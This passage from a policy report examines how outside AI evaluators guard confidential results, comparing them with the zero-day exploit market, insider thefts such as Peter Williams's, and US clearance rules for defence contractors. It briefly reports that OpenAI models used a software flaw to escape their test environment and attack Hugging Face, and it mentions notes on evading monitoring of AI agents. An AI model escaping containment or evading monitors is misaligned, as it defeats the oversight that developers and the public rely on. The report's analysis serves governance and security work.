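- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
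- Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI models possible to monitor. The letter stated that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access.

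The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI could have objected to how Korbak shared information with METR without objecting to METR's investigation or to his views on safety. A company may reasonably discipline someone who ignores its procedures, even when the recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement. But OpenAI has not said publicly which information Korbak shared or which rule he broke, so outsiders can't tell whether he was careless or just more open than his employer wanted. Wang's case, as she describes it, seems to have had nothing to do with METR.

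Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. An employee who isn't sure what an evaluator is allowed to know has a good reason to leave things out, since OpenAI is unlikely to punish anyone for answering too briefly. An evaluator can complain when a developer redacts material it has already seen, but if an employee never mentions a problem, the evaluator may not know that anything is missing.

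### How can outsiders judge a redaction?

A company can have both honest and selfish reasons for keeping the same information secret. Evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research might help a competitor, as Anthropic argues, but it might also attract regulators or alarm the public. Even if outsiders confirmed that the stated reason was true, they couldn't rule out a selfish one.

Evaluators have tried to limit the acceptable reasons for secrecy. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal, but does not let them hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. The Canadian post recommends openness by default, except for hazardous datasets, methods of attacking a model, and test questions that developers might train on. Commercial secrets, Anthropic's main concern in November, are not among these exceptions. However, the post deals mostly with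 test design, not with what evaluators learn inside a company.

Evaluators can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. In 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist OpenAI had answered. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains a similar assurance for all four participating companies, except where noted. In November METR had to tell readers the opposite about Anthropic. This makes its earlier assurances somewhat more credible, because METR evidently doesn't give them automatically.

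METR has not always judged whether a company should have withheld information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions in the public version. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that the company's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that it had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers of a METR-reviewed document therefore still need to check whether METR reviewed the omissions.

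All these assurances require readers to trust the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but as far as possible should not have to trust its judgement. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can spot a poor investigation, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts some limits on what evaluators publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

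Cotra also argues that secrecy makes it harder for companies to improve their safety practices. Competitors rarely share detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. Anthropic worries that competitors will learn too much this way. Both concerns are reasonable, and sometimes they will apply to the same information. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents might help a rival control its own agents, while details of the company's training compute would mostly help the rival build stronger ones. Anthropic has a much better case for hiding details of its training compute than for hiding how it monitors its agents.

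Gyges doubts that METR can serve as the public's judge. Besides pointing to its staff's social ties, Gyges argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR's November reports, published after this criticism, count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. In them, METR disclosed the extent of the redactions, criticised Anthropic's public wording and said Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But the concern about authority remains, because Anthropic could still give METR less access next time.

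Outsiders can also test a company's reasons for secrecy by waiting. A launch date is no longer secret after the launch, and a flaw is much safer to describe once the developer has fixed it. If a company still refused to release such information a year later, outsiders would have more reason to suspect that it was protecting its reputation. Training methods can stay valuable for longer, so waiting may not help much with the evidence Anthropic removed in November. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then check METR's conclusions against the missing evidence without exposing it to Anthropic's competitors, as long as they and their staff kept it secret.

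## What does the trade in software vulnerabilities show about trusted holders of secrets?

Nobody is known to have sold an evaluator's secrets, but outside evaluation of advanced AI models is only a few years old. People have been buying, selling and stealing software flaws for much longer, and courts and companies have described some of the thefts in detail. The firms that hold these flaws resemble evaluators in that customers trust them with dangerous information before anyone has fixed the problem.

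### Who buys a software flaw?

An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to break into a device. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits to get through them. Someone who discovers a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty. They can also sell it to a vulnerability broker, which resells it, often to a government. Some firms employ their own researchers and sell directly to governments. One of these firms, Trenchant, is a unit of the US defence company L3Harris and sells to intelligence agencies in the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

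Brokers pay far more for software flaws than software makers do. According to ForkLog, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that leaves no trace and needs no action by the owner, and up to $5 million for the Android equivalent. Google's record bounty, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws, was $605,000, about an eighth of Crowdfense's top Android price. Brokers don't tell the software's maker about the flaw, so it stays open for the buyer to use.

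Advertised prices for smartphone exploits have risen quickly. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone* reports that the broker Zerodium offered up to $1 million for iPhone exploits in 2015, and Crowdfense offered $3 million in 2018. The Russian broker Operation Zero later offered up to $20 million. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that competitors were probably paying more than their published prices, according to SecurityWeek.

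These figures are maximum offers for the most valuable flaws, and a broker may exaggerate them to attract sellers. Lesser flaws are cheaper. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that Nvwa, a now-defunct Chinese buying programme, paid much less for flaws in equipment at the edge of a network than for flaws in phones and computers.

### Why does a flaw lose its value?

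*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that a buyer pays for a zero-day on the assumption that only the buyer and the seller know about it. Buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and the longer they wait, the more likely it is to become useless. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue an update, and the exploit will work only on devices that haven't been updated.

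Devices that haven't been updated can keep an exploit useful for years. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024. Google doesn't know how the kit spread, but suspects an active market for "second hand" exploits.

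AI is making zero-days expire sooner. D'Antoine, who writes for the security firm Margin Research, calls a secret software flaw a "half-day" if AI models are already searching that software heavily, because somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. A flaw with a 2% chance each month of being found and fixed (an invented figure) has about a 78% chance of surviving a year. If AI raised the monthly chance to 15%, the flaw's chance of surviving a year would fall to about 14%.

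AI also makes exploits cheaper to produce. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security firm XBOW took six days to combine three flaws in Chrome into a chain that could run code on a Windows computer. Google has fixed all three. Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers could use AI to find and fix so many flaws that governments would have fewer to exploit.

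For now, though, AI is finding flaws faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. A manager said Microsoft's engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Aspen Digital reports that the companies using Mythos to check their own software had found more than ten thousand flaws by late May. Each flaw may last less time than before, but a thief who stole a list of unfixed flaws would get many at once.

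### Peter Williams at Trenchant

Peter Williams worked for an Australian intelligence agency before joining Trenchant, where he rose to general manager. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

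Williams signed contracts with the broker that promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The contracts included regular payments for follow-up support, so the broker was paying for his expertise as well as the code. MeriTalk reports that the US Treasury identified the broker as Operation Zero and said it had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

The Justice Department put Trenchant's loss at $35 million, but that figure is a rough estimate. According to Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, prosecutors took it from Williams, who had told the FBI that he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much. They asked the court to make him repay the full amount, but it ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million.

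Williams's contracts averaged at most $500,000 per component, although the same broker was advertising up to $20 million for complete phone exploits. He also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the period of the thefts. An employer therefore can't safely assume that well-paid staff will refuse to sell a secret worth millions for much less.

Trenchant's internal investigation shows how a senior insider can avoid suspicion. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company put Williams in charge of finding the leak. Prosecutors say he stood by as a subordinate lost their job over the leak, and he went on stealing while meeting FBI agents about the case.

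His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial, not classified, and that he had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. Even if he had, he could not control what the broker did with them. According to another Zero Day headline, he kept selling after learning that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold.

Trenchant may also have lost control of other tools. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the Coruna kit (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Google has not named the kit's maker, and nobody has publicly shown that it came from Williams.

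### The HackerOne employee

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. Researchers send it reports of flaws, and it passes them to the affected customer, so its database holds reports of many unfixed flaws. In 2022 an employee with access to the database copied reports and sent them to customers from outside the platform under a false name, hoping to collect extra bounties.

The employee had access from April 4 to June 23 and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. On June 22, one customer told HackerOne about a report that closely resembled one the customer already had. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted this was a coincidence. HackerOne cut off the employee's access within a day. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) adds that HackerOne linked the false account to the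 employee by tracing payments. HackerOne believes nobody used the stolen flaws in an attack.

The damage was small because the employee tried to sell the flaws to the companies that could fix them, and those companies already had the original reports for comparison. If the employee had sold them to a broker, no customer would have received a suspicious duplicate. HackerOne might not have noticed until someone used one of the flaws, and perhaps not even then.

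### The Hacking Team breach

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to police forces and intelligence agencies. In July 2015 an intruder took over its Twitter account and published the company's files, emails and source code. SecurityWeek put the total at 400 gigabytes, and Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* put it at 440.

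The files included exploits for unpatched flaws in Adobe's Flash Player and in Windows. Criminals soon added one of the Flash exploits to the ready-made kits they use to infect website visitors. According to Security Affairs' *Wekby APT attacks leverage Hacking Team exploits*, a hacking group called Wekby used what appeared to be the same leaked code in emails titled "Important: Flash update", which took advantage of the news that Adobe had released a fix.

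Williams's broker had a reason to keep the tools secret, because publishing them would have destroyed their value. Hacking Team's intruder published everything, so Adobe learned about the flaw at the same time as criminals did. A leak to one buyer can do harm for years without the victim knowing, while a public leak does most of its harm quickly, before people install the fix.

### Microsoft's early warnings

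Some software makers deliberately share unfixed flaws. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products so that those companies' software can block attacks as soon as the fix comes out, or sooner. The companies sign non-disclosure agreements and usually get the details about two weeks before the monthly update, according to a report in The Register quoted by Slashdot.

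In July 2025, hackers attacked dozens of government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint. A researcher had demonstrated the key flaw at a hacking contest in May. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reported that attackers began probing servers on July 7, hours after some members of Microsoft's MAPP programme had received details of the flaws. Microsoft blamed two groups linked to China, among others, and investigated whether a member had leaked the details.

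The timing was suspicious, but it does not prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned something from the contest. But TecnetOne recalls that Microsoft blamed a Chinese member of the programme for leaking details of a Windows flaw in 2012, and that people suspected that another leak had preceded the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software.

Microsoft restricted what it shares with some members without waiting for proof. The restrictions apply to members in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now receive a general written description of each flaw instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit it, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft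 stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

That remedy may already be out of date. A year later, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could discover an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes this as evidence that a rumour alone is now enough to find an exploit. If so, a written description gives an attacker much of what the code would.

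### How do states claim knowledge of flaws?

Governments want to learn about software flaws for two conflicting reasons. They can have a flaw fixed, which protects their own citizens and companies, or keep it secret and use it for spying.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, published in 2017, applies whenever the government learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. Under the policy, the government normally tells the software's maker, unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It can also disclose in a limited way, such as by telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or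 by warning allies in secret.

A board of officials from several agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, decides whether to disclose a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles the board's administrative work. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) notes that if the board votes to disclose, the government should tell the maker within seven business days when possible.

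Outsiders can't easily check how well this process works. The 2017 charter requires an annual public report, but the first one covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to a Zero Day headline. That number means little without knowing how many flaws the government kept secret. The process is also "policy not law", as one critic put it in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), so any administration can change it. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that it has to change because AI is about to produce a very large number of flaws.

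Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required companies that make network hardware or software to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The regulation also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The government encourages independent researchers to report flaws to it as well, but the two-day deadline doesn't apply to them.

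It is somewhat unclear whether the law requires a Chinese security firm to pass on a flaw that Microsoft has told it about in confidence, since the firm did not make the product. Microsoft evidently considers the risk serious. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) says China has routinely used flaws in Microsoft products against American targets. A non-disclosure agreement is weak protection if the law or officials push the recipient to share.

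If an American evaluator found a zero-day during a test, the equities process would not require the firm to tell the government, since it applies only if an agency learns of the flaw. A Chinese software company that found the same flaw in its own product would have two days to report it. Neither system was designed for dangerous-capability results, because a model's ability to help make a weapon is not a product flaw in the usual sense.

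### Where does the comparison hold?

An evaluator's secrets are perishable, like zero-days. Most test results lose value once the model goes on sale, and jailbreaks lose value once the developer blocks them. The same transcript can also help a developer build safeguards or help a criminal carry out an attack. Evaluators hold much of this material before the developer has acted on it, when a leak could do the most harm.

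The Williams case also makes some of the evaluators' confidentiality controls look incomplete. Background checks and limits on who sees what would not have stopped a trusted manager who had access to every product. In a firm of 30 people, the person investigating a leak may well be one of the few who knew the secret. An evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to have someone outside the firm run any serious investigation.

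But a thief can't use most capability results without the model. If Williams had stolen a report that an unreleased model could break into corporate networks, Operation Zero could have sold it as intelligence, but no buyer could have used the report to break into anything.

A developer also can't patch a dangerous capability the way Apple patches a phone. Safeguards usually leave the ability in place, and other companies' models may soon have it too. So while telling a software maker about a flaw starts a process that can end the danger, a developer told that its model can help design a pathogen still faces a difficult decision about whether and how to release the model.

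Thefts of evaluation results would also be harder to detect. The FBI discovered that a foreign broker had Trenchant's tools, a HackerOne customer noticed a duplicate report, and Microsoft grew suspicious after hackers attacked SharePoint. In each case, the thief or the buyer had to do something visible to profit. A rival developer, however, could use stolen test scores to adjust its plans quietly.

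Stolen evaluation results, however, have no obvious market. Brokers advertise for exploits and publish their prices, so Williams could easily find a buyer. No broker is known to publish a price for a model's test scores, and an employee who approached a foreign government or a rival developer would risk being reported. But an employee could profit from the results without finding a buyer by betting on prediction markets.

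### Which holdings come closest to exploits?

Some of what evaluators hold resembles an exploit much more closely than a test score does.

| Holding | Can a thief use it without the model? | What can end the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in real software that a model found during a test | Yes, perhaps with more work | The maker fixes it and users install the update |
| Working bypass of a model's safeguards | No, but anyone can get access once the model is on sale | The developer blocks it |
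| Key to an unreleased or unrestricted model | The key provides access to the model | The developer or evaluator cancels it |
| Transcript of a successful attack or a dangerous answer | Sometimes | Fixing any flaws it uses; nobody can withdraw a correct answer about biology |
| Dangerous-capability score | No | Nothing removes the ability, but the score is less of a secret after release |

A flaw that a model finds in real software is a zero-day, no matter who ran the test. OpenAI's models used one to escape from their test environment before attacking Hugging Face, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography that they had found while testing unreleased models. An evaluator that runs thousands of hacking exercises on real software may have transcripts containing evidence of software flaws that nobody has noticed yet. A thief with a capable model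 could search stolen transcripts for these flaws.

Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that evaluators also need to protect their notes on such flaws. If one sentence in a draft report names the program and the kind of weakness, that might be enough for an attacker's AI agent to work out the rest. An evaluator that removes the exploit code but circulates that sentence would be making the same trade-off Microsoft made in 2025, when it was safer to do so.

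The evaluator then has to decide whom to tell. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found by AI, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on such flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the programme's promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to fix first. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might need the developer's permission before telling the maintainers, and the flaw would stay open while it waited.

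Working bypasses of safeguards come next. A jailbreak for an unreleased model is useless to most thieves until launch, when it works for anyone with an account unless the developer has fixed it. Only an insider or a misbehaving model could use notes like those from METR's work inside Anthropic, which describe how to evade the monitoring of a company's own AI agents.

Bypasses are easier to fix than phone flaws in one respect, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. The Coruna criminals, by contrast, could still attack iPhones whose owners hadn't installed an update nearly two years old. A developer that has released its model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

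Evaluators can also make do with fewer of these secrets than brokers. A broker's business depends on flaws staying unfixed, and Hacking Team needed a stock of them to serve its customers. An evaluator wants the developer to fix a bypass and has little use for it afterwards, except to check that the fix works, including in the next model. It could then delete its copy or hand it to the developer. A thief who broke in a year later would find mostly bypasses that no longer worked, provided the developers had fixed them.

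## What would it mean to treat evaluators like cleared defence contractors?

Peter Williams's lawyer described the tools Williams sold to a Russian broker as commercial, not classified. The US has a much stricter system for companies that hold the government's classified information, covering more than 12,500 sites. That system is an obvious model for anyone who thinks evaluators should meet a tougher standard than a confidentiality agreement and a security certificate.

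### How the US system works

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the rules, which are Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, enforces them for an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

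A company needs a facility clearance before any of its employees can see classified information. The clearance is a finding about the company and the people who own and run it, not about a building. The company can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that it needs classified access. The company must also be organised under US law, be located in the US and have a record of lawful conduct. It needs cleared people in three roles, though one employee can hold more than one of them: a senior manager who is accountable for the site, a security officer, and an official who runs the insider-threat programme.

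Each employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement with the government, and a need-to-know. The government decides whether the person is eligible, and the employer decides whether the work requires access. An employer may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

For the insider-threat programme, the company must gather and combine information that might point to a dishonest or compromised employee, and train all cleared staff every year to recognise the signs. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. It must tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to its cleared staff, damaging information about them (but not rumours), and any loss of classified material. After a loss, the company must investigate and promptly file a first report, then a final one that names whoever was responsible and describes any punishment.

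Evaluators have no comparable general duty to report. METR told the affected developer about its stolen key and later chose to publish an account. Mandatory reporting would give outsiders a more complete record, but METR relies on staff to admit small mistakes, and they might be less willing to do so if their names went into a government file. GAO found that contractors themselves report most security violations, so the prospect of punishment evidently doesn't stop everyone from reporting.

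### Most of an evaluator's secrets can't be classified

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. A transcript from a private test of a private company's model doesn't qualify, however dangerous its contents. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Department of Energy may classify it even when private organisations generated it. A model's answer about nuclear bomb design could therefore become classified, but its answer about a pathogen generally could not unless the government had some part in the test.

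There are two ways to treat evaluators like cleared contractors. An agency could commission the tests, which would let it classify the results and bring in DCSA. Or developers could copy the rules into their own contracts with evaluators. Those contracts could require need-to-know access, insider monitoring and incident reports, but they couldn't provide government background investigations or DCSA inspections.

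### Foreign ownership, control or influence

DCSA considers a company under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest could steer its management in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. The company then can't get a clearance until it accepts a remedy. Remedies for foreign ownership become stricter as the owner's power grows.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What changes |
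|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder can't choose a board member | The board formally shuts the shareholder out of classified information and confirms this every year |
| Security control agreement | The shareholder is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive material may need a separate government finding |
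| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Cleared US citizens exercise the owner's votes, and the company's access has no extra limits |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10% of a company's voting stock but can't appoint a director. A board resolution may be enough in that case.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may depend on foreign donors. To limit their influence, DCSA can ask an organisation to diversify its income, end certain agreements, show that it could survive without the foreign money, or separate the team that does classified work. DCSA can also assign specific oversight duties to independent board members, according to the rules in the eCFR.

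Some evaluators may have to disclose foreign ties even without a clearance. Latham & Watkins' *DoD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures* describes a rule proposed in May 2026 that would cover most defence awards above $5 million. The law firm expects the rule to raise DCSA's yearly caseload of foreign-ownership reviews from about 2,000 to 41,000.

### What a 60-person evaluator would have to change

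Suppose a US nonprofit has 60 staff, 15 of them foreign citizens. A third of its income comes from donors overseas, one of its directors is British, and all its work runs on a commercial cloud service. A federal agency wants it to compare models' answers with classified knowledge about biological weapons, and agrees to sponsor it.

The first changes would be to the leadership. If the executive director were one of the foreign citizens, an American would almost certainly have to become the accountable senior manager. The British director could probably stay if DCSA agreed and the board passed a resolution excluding that director from classified information.

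The nonprofit would then have to declare its foreign ties on a form. Industry representatives on NISPPAC (2026), which advises the government on these rules, complained that one question on the form covers any agreement with a foreign person and can take a company months to answer. An evaluator might have to list its overseas donors, any contract with the UK's AI Security Institute, and its agreements with foreign developers. DCSA might decide that a third of the budget was too much to take from abroad.

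The 15 foreign staff would be barred from almost all of the classified work. DCSA can grant a foreigner limited access in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a contract and no suitable American is readily available. This access never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information.

For classified work, the evaluator would also have to replace its cloud account with a computer system that the government has authorised, in a suitable building or at a government site. The model would have to run on an authorised system too, because a tester can't type a classified question into a developer's ordinary API. The evaluator would therefore need the developer's help before starting.

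Small organisations may soon be able to do classified work without building their own cleared facilities. The NISPPAC minutes describe a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems.

The nonprofit could also keep most of its organisation unchanged. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for universities, suggests putting the clearance in a separate legal entity that is financially and legally independent enough. The nonprofit might move 12 American researchers and three managers into such an entity. The other 45 staff could work as before, but they couldn't check their colleagues' classified results, even if one of them was the best biologist.

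This would be harder for Irregular. Most of its staff were in Israel in 2025, so it would probably need a US company with its own American managers and technical staff.

### How long it takes and what it costs

ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest averages for contractors' first clearances in 2026:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
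| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Other official figures look much better because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but that figure covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. If both figures described the same group of people, the slowest tenth of investigations would average about 430 days. The groups differ somewhat, so this is a rough estimate, but a small evaluator could easily have an essential researcher in that slowest tenth.

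DCSA doesn't publish an average time for a facility clearance. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete. In its plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, DCSA aims to finish 90% of cases within 14 days of receiving a package (DCSA, 2026). Preparing the premises can take longer than clearing the people. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. If the imaginary nonprofit could start that work only after its managers had Top Secret clearances, it would wait roughly 20 to 26 months in total. Working at a government site could be much quicker.

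Jones points out that DCSA funds contractors' clearances, so the nonprofit wouldn't pay for them. Its own costs would be a security officer's time, separate computers and premises, and perhaps some lost donations. The fees DCSA would cover are modest. A Top Secret investigation cost $5,890 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, and DCSA (2025) said it planned to keep prices the same for 2027. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists continuous vetting, which checks records automatically after someone gets a clearance, at $7.40 a month per person. For the nonprofit's 15 cleared staff, the total would be about $88,000 at the start and $1,300 a year after that.

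### Snowden, Martin and the Navy's contractor

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton on a National Security Agency (NSA) contract, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents about NSA surveillance. He had a Top Secret clearance and has said he took the job to get access to information. He acted because he thought the public should know what the NSA was doing. Evaluators hire people who worry about dangerous AI, and one of them might likewise think the public should know about an alarming result that a developer was keeping quiet.

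Harold Martin also held a Top Secret clearance and worked for Booz Allen, among other contractors. Over about two decades he took home secret material that prosecutors put at up to 50 terabytes. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone, and if he hadn't, investigators could not have caught him by watching for a buyer or a leak.

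In June 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for use on submarines. The data was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that the material could count as classified when combined.

The Navy theft may be the most relevant of the three, because an evaluator with a clearance would probably be in the same position as that contractor. It would have a well-guarded system for a few classified tests, while the developers' secrets and most of its transcripts stayed on ordinary computers. METR's key was on a researcher's personal server, and no facility clearance would have covered a key to public models. The Defense Department has since introduced a separate certification scheme for contractors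 that handle sensitive unclassified data, but it also protects the government's information, not secrets that one private company shares with another.

Snowden and Martin took their documents before the current rules were fully in place. Contractors didn't have to set up insider-threat programmes until late 2016, and continuous vetting replaced most periodic reinvestigations in the early 2020s. The newer rules haven't ended such leaks. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on Discord. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors knew of his suspicious behaviour and failed to report it fully.

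Three famous leakers among millions of cleared people are weak evidence of how often clearance fails, and nobody knows how many leaks it has prevented. Routine inspections give a broader picture. GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in the 2025 fiscal year and 1,032 weaknesses that contractors still had to fix in September 2025. Many of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. The total is about one violation for every 15 cleared sites, counting only those that somebody noticed and reported.

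DCSA told its superiors in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared industry properly. It has carried out more inspections since, and Jones notes that over 99% of the contractors it rated in 2025 were satisfactory or better. But DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for each year an inspection is late. If an evaluator did its classified work at a government site, its own offices would hold nothing classified, and a single DCSA centre would oversee them along with roughly 5,000 similar sites. DCSA's regional staff said in all 12 of GAO's focus groups that this centre had too few people.

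### What clearance screens for

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists loyalty to the United States, honesty, reliability and discretion among the qualities investigators look for. They also look for conflicting allegiances and anything that could expose an applicant to blackmail. They can check government records and question people in ways that METR probably can't in its background and reference checks.

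The director of the office that hears contractors' clearance cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so an evaluator should not expect clearance to weed out many of its staff. The screening may still be strict, because it may deter people who expect to fail or who plan to spy from applying.

Screening is also poor at predicting changes in a person's views. Continuous vetting might pick up an arrest or a large debt, but it probably won't reveal that a researcher has come to distrust a developer. A clearance doesn't make anyone less likely to forget a setting or put a key in the wrong place, either.

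Limiting access to a secret may reduce the risk of leaks more than vetting does. Suppose each employee who knows it has a 0.5% chance of deliberately leaking it in a given year, the invented figure used earlier. If 15 people know the secret, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 7%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to about 3.7%. Telling only five of them, with no extra vetting, would reduce it to about 2.5%.

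### Would a federally funded research centre fit better?

Clearance mainly protects government secrets from foreign powers. Evaluators' clients also need protection from one another. The US Air Force faced this problem after it hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, in 1954 to direct the engineering of its long-range missiles. The company would see other manufacturers' work, so the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware. After a merger created the company that became TRW, rival manufacturers objected that a competitor still had inside knowledge. In 1960 the Air Force helped set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of the advisory work.

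The Aerospace Corporation now runs one of about 40 federally funded research and development centres. Others include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and several centres run by RAND and MITRE. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, these centres get more access than ordinary contractors to government and suppliers' data, including trade secrets. In return, they must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, and they may not use this access to compete with private companies. They must also disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them, which reviews the arrangement at least every five years.

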